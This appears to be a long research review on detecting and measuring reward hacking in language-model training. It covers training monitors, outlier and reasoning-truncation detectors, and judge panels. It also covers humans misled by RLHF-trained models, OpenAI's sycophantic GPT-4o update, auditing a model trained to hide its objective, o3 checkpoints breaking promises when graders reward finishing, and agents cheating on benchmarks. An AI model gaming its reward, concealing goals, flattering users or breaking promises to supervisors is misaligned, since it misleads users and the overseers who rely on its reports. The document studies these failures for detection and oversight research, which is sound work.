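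The classifier also learns to distinguish two kinds of training data that differ in more ways than gaming. Its output probability would rise with the share of School of Reward Hacks in the mixture even if it had learned only to recognise that dataset's style. A useful control would be a third set of models trained on honest responses to the same prompts. If the monitor also flagged those models, it would be detecting features of the dataset other than gaming.

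The monitor can raise an alarm before a response is complete. Its signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama, but grew towards the end in Qwen. A developer watching a training run, however, wants a warning at an early checkpoint, not just early in a response. The models with 5% gamed examples are a rough stand-in for a policy that has just begun to game, but their gaming came from the School of Reward Hacks dataset. Nobody has yet shown that the monitor recognises a policy that discovers a learned metric's flaws on its own, though it has been tried on some open-ended text, because School of Reward Hacks includes short writing tasks.

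Separate evidence links a policy's internal activity to the quality of its chat responses and summaries. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that responses with the same preference label had more similar activity in the deeper layers than responses with different labels. They fed this activity into the reward model and kept updating part of that model as the policy changed. Policies trained this way had win rates 5 to 8 percentage points higher on a chat benchmark and about 6 points higher on summaries.

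This method is a way to reduce reward hacking, but it doesn't show when reward hacking happens. The updates also use the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the better and worse examples. If an exploit already earns the highest score, the update will train the reward model to prefer it.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

*InfoRM* (2024) looks for reward hacking in the reward model's internal representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the method and tested it more widely. Their reward model compresses each text into a short vector before scoring it. Training maximises

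I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S is the vector, Y is the human preference, λ is a constant, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first part encourages the vector to keep whatever predicts the preference. The second penalises it for keeping anything else.

The detector then asks how far a new text's vector s lies from those of the original model's texts. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

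D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the original vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance means that a shift counts for more in a direction where the original texts hardly vary. Suppose the vectors have two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A text half a unit from the mean in the first dimension is at a distance of 0.5, while one half a unit away in the second is at a distance of 5. If the original vectors follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them lie beyond 3.03, so the second text is an outlier and the first isn't.

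Miao and colleagues track the share of the policy's texts that fall beyond the 1% limit. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests for help and potentially harmful requests. With a standard reward model, this share started low and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the original fell late in the same runs. Texts that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much further from the original policy's texts than the trained policy's other texts.

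In one respect, this is stronger evidence than results from a planted bias, because nobody put the flaws into these reward models and the policies found them through ordinary reinforcement learning on open-ended text. But GPT-4 worked from a list of familiar problems: excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and wordy or repetitive text. If a policy had learned to invent quotations, GPT-4 might have labelled the results as normal.

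The method depends on the compressed representation. Both papers found that outliers in a standard reward model's representation don't reliably correspond to hacked texts. However, a developer can train a policy with a standard reward model and use the compressed model only to monitor it, as Miao and colleagues did, though this requires training another reward model.

Outlier detection also measures only how unusual a text is for the original model. In these experiments, the policy's normal responses stayed close to the original ones, so ordinary improvement wasn't flagged. A shortcut that was already common might not be flagged either. Many chat models already end answers with "feel free to ask", so a policy that did so every time could stay near the centre while its outputs became monotonous. Comparing whole batches would catch this, because the average vector would move even if no single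 text looked unusual.

The team removes extreme texts from the original sample before estimating the mean and covariance, so more than 1% of ordinary texts probably fall outside the 1% limit. Developers should measure the share of outliers in fresh texts from the original model and look for a rise above that level.

Miao and colleagues also add the distance to the training objective as a penalty. The resulting policies had few outliers, but the penalty directly optimises for this, so it isn't independent evidence that they stopped gaming the reward. The policies also did better in GPT-4's comparisons, which is more informative.

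### How much reasoning does the reward require?

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for policies that write out their reasoning before they answer, based on the idea that an exploit usually takes less work than the task. The test cuts off a policy's reasoning at various points, forces the policy to answer immediately, and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

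If a policy earns the reward 90% of the time wherever its reasoning is cut off, the area is 0.9. If it earns nothing until it has done 80% of the reasoning and always succeeds after that, the area is 0.2. The test flags a response as hacked if its area exceeds the original policy's average.

The team planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks. One loophole put the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's number. In another, the program that checked answers accepted any negative number. Policies learned to use these loopholes while writing reasoning that looked sound. For a policy that used the disguised answers, the test reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On code, the corresponding scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1.

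During training, the area rose sharply when the policy began to use the loophole and stayed flat in a clean run. Reasoning length and KL divergence, two obvious warning signs, changed in much the same way in both runs, so an alarm based on either would not have distinguished the two runs.

The method still achieved an F1 above 0.8 when only a quarter of the training problems contained the disguised answer. It can also help identify the loophole. When asked to compare responses grouped by area, a language model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole.

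Nobody has validated this test on open-ended text, and its main assumption is doubtful there. A policy can write a reasonable summary with little or no reasoning, so an honest response may also earn most of its reward early. A policy that adds a closing phrase worth half a point can do so wherever its reasoning is cut, which could raise the area by 0.5. But the area would also rise if the policy had become better at writing first drafts. To distinguish these cases, the test would need a reference score for the early answers as well as the proxy score.

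It also can't be used on a policy that doesn't reason in writing, and one of the team's smaller policies stopped reasoning altogether after learning the coding loophole. Adding the area to the training reward would be risky, because the policy might learn to produce the hacked answer only at the end of its reasoning. The team expects this but didn't test it.

### Several natural biases at once

A real learned metric has many flaws, and a policy can exploit several of them in the same run. The agent and the reasoning test have each been tried on one planted flaw at a time. The outlier share has been tested on natural flaws, but the results were compared against GPT-4's short list of symptoms. It isn't known whether any of these signals would reliably warn of several natural biases spreading together.

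Detectors may miss reward hacking during training if it is spread across several shortcuts. Suppose four shortcuts each appear in 6% of outputs and each adds half a point to an output's score. Together they raise the average score by 0.12, which meets CHERRL's strictest threshold for the reward gap. But if each appears in fewer than 15% of the top-scoring outputs, none meets the prevalence threshold, so CHERRL's rule would detect no onset. A detector that looks for one dominant pattern could miss the hacking for the same reason.

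An early, harmless change can also mask a later, damaging one. If a warm tone took over at step 68 and self-praise at step 460, a detector that compared everything with the original model would raise an alarm at step 68 and keep raising it. The developer might decide that the tone was harmless, ignore the alarm, and miss the more damaging self-praise. To catch both, the detector would need a new baseline each time the developer accepted a change.

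To test this, researchers would train policies against an ordinary reward model or LLM judge, with its natural flaws left in. They could also plant three small biases with low, medium and high odds ratios, so that they knew at least some of the correct answers. Because hacking can start at different times in identical runs, they would need perhaps five runs per setting, and they would test policies of at least two sizes. Every tenth step, they would save the policy's outputs for a fixed set of prompts, along with its internal activity.

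People would compare outputs from each checkpoint with the original model's, without knowing which was which. The main reference point would be the training step at which their preference for the policy peaked while the proxy score kept rising. Detecting a fall in the policy's win rate from 60% to 50% takes about 390 comparisons at each checkpoint. The researchers could save money by having people rate widely spaced checkpoints first, then those near the peak. The correlation tracker in the Evaluator Stress Test also relies on human ratings during training, so its cost would have to include any ratings it used.

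The detectors would process the log one checkpoint at a time and could raise an alarm at any checkpoint. The researchers would also test them on runs in which human ratings never fell, such as runs with a strong KL penalty. If a detector raised no false alarms in 20 such runs, its false-alarm rate would probably be below 14%. The researchers would record how many steps passed between the peak and the alarm, and which exploits the detector identified. They would confirm each exploit with a perturbation test.

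Every detector should also have to beat a simple script that lists the words, phrases and layouts whose frequency has risen most since the start of training. If the script did as well as the agent on the planted biases but missed the natural ones, the planted biases would have been too easy to detect. An alarm that came slightly after the peak could still be useful, as long as the developer could go back to an earlier saved checkpoint.

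## What can serve as the reference for true quality?

Stress tests and training monitors mostly compare a proxy score with a reference score and treat a widening gap as a sign of reward hacking. This works only if the reference makes different mistakes from the proxy. An error that both scores share doesn't show up in the gap, as can happen when both are translation metrics built on the same pretrained model.

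If a policy learns to invent quotations and both judges reward them, their scores rise together and the developer sees what looks like an improvement. The gap between them can also widen when the text is no worse, for example if the reference judge penalises a harmless change such as extra headings.

### Ensembles of reward models

An early response to this problem was to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that their errors would differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the errors differed in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

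On held-out comparisons, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on text that one of them had selected. When one reward model picked the best of n responses, models from the same pretraining run scored its picks higher than models from other runs did. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Some of the agreement between related models therefore comes from their shared pretraining and is not evidence of quality.

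On Reddit posts, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five models from one pretraining run and 90% for five from different runs. But policies trained with reinforcement learning still learned exploits that all five members rewarded. Chat policies wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer opportunities for errors.

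Ensembles of reward models are commonly safeguarded by subtracting the members' standard deviation from their average score, but this does nothing when the members all agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree about borderline texts but extrapolate in the same way far from their training data, where optimisation takes the policy. The earlier *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a more optimistic conclusion, but its preference labels were synthetic. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, has reduced the compute ensembles require and again stressed the need for diverse reward signals.

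The choice of reference also changed how much reward hacking the experiment revealed. One reference was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model with a grading prompt. PaLM 2's scores showed more reward hacking, so a developer who used only the larger T5 model would have underestimated it.

### A panel from three companies

Judges from different companies should share fewer errors than copies of one model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against one LLM judge and graded them with a panel of three others: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each prompt was a medical or scientific question with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge considered met. In each subject, the team trained the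 main 7-billion-parameter policy once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

The panel graded the same responses on the same criteria, so any difference in score comes from how the judges apply the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion that the training judge credits and the panel rejects a verifier failure. To see whether training makes such failures more common, they look every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

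Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
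| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend is more informative than the level. Two responses to the same question always differ a little, so some credits would be new even without training, and a careless judge would award many of those new credits wrongly. But chance doesn't explain a rise of 26 percentage points. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise with the weak medical judge.

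Results on HealthBench were similar. The policy trained with the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but GPT-4.1 graded the responses, so this check used new criteria and still used a language model as the judge.

### How independent is the panel?

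GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts a criterion and GPT-5.4 makes the same error, the failure won't be counted, and the measured exploitation rate will be too low. The rate would be too high if the panel members were too strict in the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for failures. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports trusting the panel over GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range. The expert labels are therefore no reason to side with the panel when it rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B credited, and some of the 15–28% could be the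 panel's own mistakes.

The experts also labelled responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained to satisfy a judge. The panel may be less accurate on text from such policies, for the same reason that reward models often are.

Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95–97% of criteria. This seems closer than its agreement with the experts, though the two comparisons used different measures and different responses. The experts' labels may be noisy, since human graders often disagree about such criteria, or the three models may share errors that experts don't make. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

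The kinds of mistakes the judges made give some reason to suspect that the panel shares them. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases the judge had accepted a partly met requirement as fully met, in 34.6% it had credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it had matched the criterion too loosely. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. The team concludes that the mistakes reflect general limits of rubric grading. If so, the panel probably makes them too. We can't tell how often from the sorted cases, because they include only mistakes that all three panel members caught.

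### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward bad text if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model with the policy trained by the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

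| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on avoiding errors and other faults. A policy can earn most of that weight by writing more. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. Training another policy with more weight on avoiding errors would test the explanation.

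Two reasonable references for true quality can give opposite results. On HealthBench, the policy's rubric score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall rating without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

It is unclear whether the rating without rubrics is the right one. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they target exactly what the trained policy does badly, so they may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. The experts had checked only individual criteria, so doctors could help settle the matter by comparing 100 pairs of whole responses without knowing which model wrote which. If they preferred the original in 78 pairs, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, small enough to rule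 out an even split.

### Using the policy as its own reference

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint may cost too much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric C into the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each question x, and calculate

Δ = E[ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, C)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to response y, first without the rubric and then with it. If a response averages −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

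The policy can serve as a reference here because it does well when given the criteria. The panel scored the original medical model at 0.75 when the model's prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. The policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The timing is better evidence, because two curves that both rise for much of a run will correlate anyway. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. Stopping by the gap had only a small practical benefit. Across three policy sizes with the weak medical judge, it lost at most 0.13% of reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

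Using the gap also means treating the rubric as the goal. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the original model. The gap can reveal that the training judge is making mistakes, but not that the rubric is incomplete. It also has no direct equivalent for a metric such as COMET, which has no written criteria to put in a prompt.

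### Watching two scores diverge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a single reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but test the policy on prompts and rubrics unlike those in training. They trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical or research questions. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it didn't supply the training reward.

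They track the proxy–reference gap, which is the difference between the two judges' average scores, and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects. If criteria have equal weight, the two measures are linked by

gap = overclaim − underclaim,

where underclaim is the share that only the reference judge credits. At step 600 of the largest science run, GPT-4o-mini credited 89.5% of criteria and Claude 46.0%. Overclaim was 43.4% and underclaim only 0.1%, so the gap and the overclaim fraction were almost the same number and don't count as separate evidence. Both are still worth reporting, because 10% overclaim and 10% underclaim would give a gap of zero.

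Yang and colleagues look for divergence between the judges' scores rather than interpreting the size of the gap, since one judge may simply be stricter. In the medical run with the largest policy, both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from a low of 29 points to 44. In the science run, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A fixed bias can't produce this pattern, because it would shift Claude's whole curve by the same amount.

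A bias that depends on the text could lower the average score even if quality stayed the same. Suppose Claude took ten points off every response with template headings, whatever the content, and the share of such responses grew from 10% to 90%. The average score it gives would fall by eight points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but the decline in quality appears to be real. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science response ran to the length limit.

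As a remedy, the team leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Compared with ordinary training, this raised Claude's average score late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the team ran most settings only once. The largest medical gain, from 23.2% to 26.2%, came from one of two runs with the same settings, and the other scored 23.1%. A developer comparing reference scores between training methods needs several runs of each, however good the reference is.

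### Can training mislead human readers?

Human raters, an alternative to a model-based reference, may share the reward model's weaknesses because the reward model learns from human judgments. If people tend to believe confident arguments, a policy that learns to write them will raise both the proxy score and the human ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and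 didn't know whether the original or the trained model had written the text.

The team trained the reading policy with two reward models, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from general chat preferences. The programming reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Training barely improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs on questions that both models got wrong.

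| Task | Training reward | False approvals before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained policies, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, false approvals rose much less, which suggests the flawed rewards were responsible.

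Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to replicate the work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

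In the original paper, Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as training inputs for the reading policy, but not the passage. If the list is complete, the policy had to produce arguments about a text it wasn't given, and inventing evidence would have been an easy way to do so. The reward model trained on arguments apparently wasn't given the passage either, so it couldn't penalise an invented quotation.

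The size of the effect is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary training does to a policy. The human judgments are still useful evidence about readers, because bugs in the training code don't change what the evaluators approved. Evaluators who had three minutes and a fluent argument for a wrong answer approved that answer about two times in three. A developer can't assume that a quick human check would catch a policy that had learned to write this way, whatever the cause.

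### Would experts do better?

Three minutes is very little time for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. Even before training, evaluators got about 41–43% of the reading questions wrong, when random guessing would get 50% wrong. The correct answers come from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can answer these questions, though those readers didn't have to resist a misleading argument. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, and they say this needs study.

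The translation study by Kovacs and colleagues also supports using experts. Its annotators marked more errors in translations that six neural metrics had scored as improvements.

Giving evaluators tools is a less certain remedy. The programmers could run the code, yet their false approvals rose by 18 percentage points. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark uses about 34. The training reward also consisted of simple tests, so the evaluators were largely repeating a check the policy had learned to pass. A tool makes a human reference more independent only if evaluators use it to check something the proxy doesn't.

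Giving readers more time also doesn't help if they like the exploit itself, as some may have liked the flattery from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2025. Readers who check claims against a source can catch an invented quotation, but flattery may contain no false claim to check.

Researchers could test what helps by randomly assigning evaluators to three minutes, twenty minutes or no time limit, and giving half of each group a tool that finds the passage behind each claim. All evaluators would judge texts written before and after training by a policy that could see the passage. If false approvals rose after training only in the three-minute groups, developers could solve the problem by paying for more careful reading. If they also rose among experts with unlimited time, developers would need to treat human approval as sceptically as any other proxy.

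### Measuring independence before relying on it

Developers have no standard way to measure how independent two references are. Agreement between them doesn't show independence, since they may share mistakes. The useful measure is how often one reference misses the gamed texts that the other missed.

Suppose judge A misses 200 out of 1,000 gamed texts. Judge B also misses 200, and 150 of them are the same ones. Judge C misses 400, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it misses only 80 of A's 200. Adding B to A leaves 150 gamed texts undetected, while adding C leaves 80, even though B is more accurate than C. COMET may pair poorly with other metrics built on the same pretrained model, since they may share mistakes. C might reject more good texts, though, so a developer would also have to count false alarms.

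Researchers should measure this on text from optimised policies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more as training went on, and their shared preference for lists did little harm until a policy began to exploit it. A direct test is to optimise against judge A and see how much of its error appears in judge B's score:

transfer = (ΔB − Δq) / (ΔA − Δq),

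where each Δ is the change in a score during optimisation and Δq is the change in true quality. In the earlier example of two metrics with a shared error, A's score rose by 1 point, B's by 0.75 and true quality by 0.5. The transfer there is 0.5, so half of A's false improvement also appears in B's score. A transfer of 0 means that B saw none of it, and 1 means that B was no help at all.

Computing Δq requires knowing true quality, which the references are meant to estimate. Researchers would therefore have to start with material where people can establish the truth given enough time, such as questions about long passages, summaries of documents with known facts, and short translations that several bilingual readers have checked. They would optimise a policy against each judge in turn and measure the transfer to every other judge, including human readers with different time limits. With 200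 gamed texts that one judge missed, they could estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, the share that another judge also missed.

They would then have to test whether the results hold across tasks. If the same pairs of judges shared the fewest errors in reading, summarisation and translation, a developer could reasonably use those pairs for open-ended chat, where true quality is much harder to establish. If the best pairs differed by task, developers would have to measure independence again for each new product, using enough careful human judgments to estimate Δq.

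## What evaluation before release would reveal these failures?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The update had done well in the company's automated evaluations and in a trial with users.

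### How a flattering model passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several signals already used in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter account from the days after the release, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the new signal.

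OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it required before a release measured it. The company released the new version because it gave the good evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' unease.

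The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that produced the new reward signal. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings raises both the reward and the A/B result. A larger A/B test would have given a more precise result with the same error. The expert testers, whose judgment was more independent of the reward, did notice something.

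OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests look good. It's hard to know how much weight to give a vague objection, because testers may also have doubts about harmless updates. A developer could use each objection to decide what to measure. If a tester finds the tone wrong, people could compare responses from the old and new models without knowing which is which, and choose the one that is more honest with the user. About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference.

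### Testing the auditors

When a check finds nothing, a developer needs to know how often it would have found a real problem. To test this with human auditors, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams who didn't know the model's objective then investigated it, and three identified the objective.

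Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then sampled several responses to each prompt, counted how many of the biases each response exploited, and used DPO to make responses that exploited more of them more likely. They left five biases out of this stage. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its objective when questioned.

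DPO also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often, although it had only read about them. This suggests it had learned a general habit of doing whatever reward models supposedly like. The evidence for such a habit is weaker than in the original study. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias, the Llama model exploited it only slightly more than it followed preferences attributed to other people or institutions, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

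Simple black-box methods, which use only the model's outputs, failed. An automated interrogator held 100 conversations with the model at each stage of training. It often extracted the objective at first, but almost never after the last stage. In the original study, having the model write the user's next message produced information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero. With 100 samples per method, only the drop from 11.4% is clear, because a method that works 1.2% of the time would have about a 30% chance of producing nothing in 100 attempts.

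Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine the 20 internal features that were most active at the start of the model's responses. One of them was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it recommended a film or added needless decimal places. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor might not have recognised what it meant. The team didn't run a new auditing game and doesn't know whether the feature would have helped.

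These black-box tests counted how often the model talked about reward models, but a developer doesn't need a model to describe its behavior to find out whether it games its metric. In the example conversations, the model remarks that July has 31.0 days and ends an explanation of photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. A reader who compared a few hundred such responses with the original Llama model's might well have noticed these habits, but the replication didn't test this. For a translation model, comparing outputs is the only one of these black-box options that makes sense, because the model can't answer questions about its behavior.

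### When good behaviour depends on the grader

A model can also do well in an evaluation because it has learned to do what graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. The translation policy that produced hotel reviews could exploit BLEURT without any beliefs about it, and a reward-seeking model may never misbehave as long as graders reward good behaviour.

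The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, measures this by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tune two copies on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a coding style f and the model's developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(grader likes f, developer doesn't) − rate_f(developer likes f, grader doesn't),

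where rate_f is how often a copy uses style f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the developer has a gap of −1. If the documents merely make the style more familiar, both copies should use it more, and the effect roughly cancels out.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results from about 300 samples per condition.

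| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The more important result is that the gap grew during training. It also grew on average in 14 coding evaluations with neutral features, such as the choice of quotation marks.

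The method also gave sensible results on models whose behavior was already known. When Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, the model's average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less for another model, Kimi K2.5, in which Redwood thought the hacking was less firmly established.

Given these results, a developer can conclude less from a good score. The late checkpoint would look honest in a test if it believed the graders rewarded honesty, but that would be little evidence of how it behaves when it believes only finished tasks count. Training the model to pass the test might just teach it more about the grader. One partial remedy is to evaluate it on prompts that look like ordinary use, which give it less reason to think about a grader. Testing openly for reward-seeking is unreliable. In one example from Højmark and colleagues,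 GPT-5.5 treats a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and writes the code the user would want.

All of these experiments use coding or other agent tasks. Researchers could adapt the method to prose by teaching one copy of a chat model that graders like headings and readers don't, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy used many more headings than the second, that would show that the model writes for the grader. Equal use wouldn't rule out reward hacking, because a model may add headings out of habit, regardless of what it was taught about graders and readers.

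### What the public benchmarks cover

Two recent public benchmarks measure reward hacking in released models, and a developer might hope to use them instead of building a new test. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in situations where they can cheat. Each task implies that the agent should do its own work, but a planted clue leads to a shortcut, such as a file with the answers. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it opens the file. The overall score averages ten categories, and across nine agents it ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

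In one category, creative writing, the agent writes a story to a brief for an interviewer who is assessing its writing ability, and it cheats if it reads another candidate's story. Claude Opus 5.5 never did this, GPT-6 Astra did it in 35% of attempts, and Grok 4.7 did it in all of them. The score does not measure the agent's own prose, so an agent that padded its story to please an LLM judge would count as honest.

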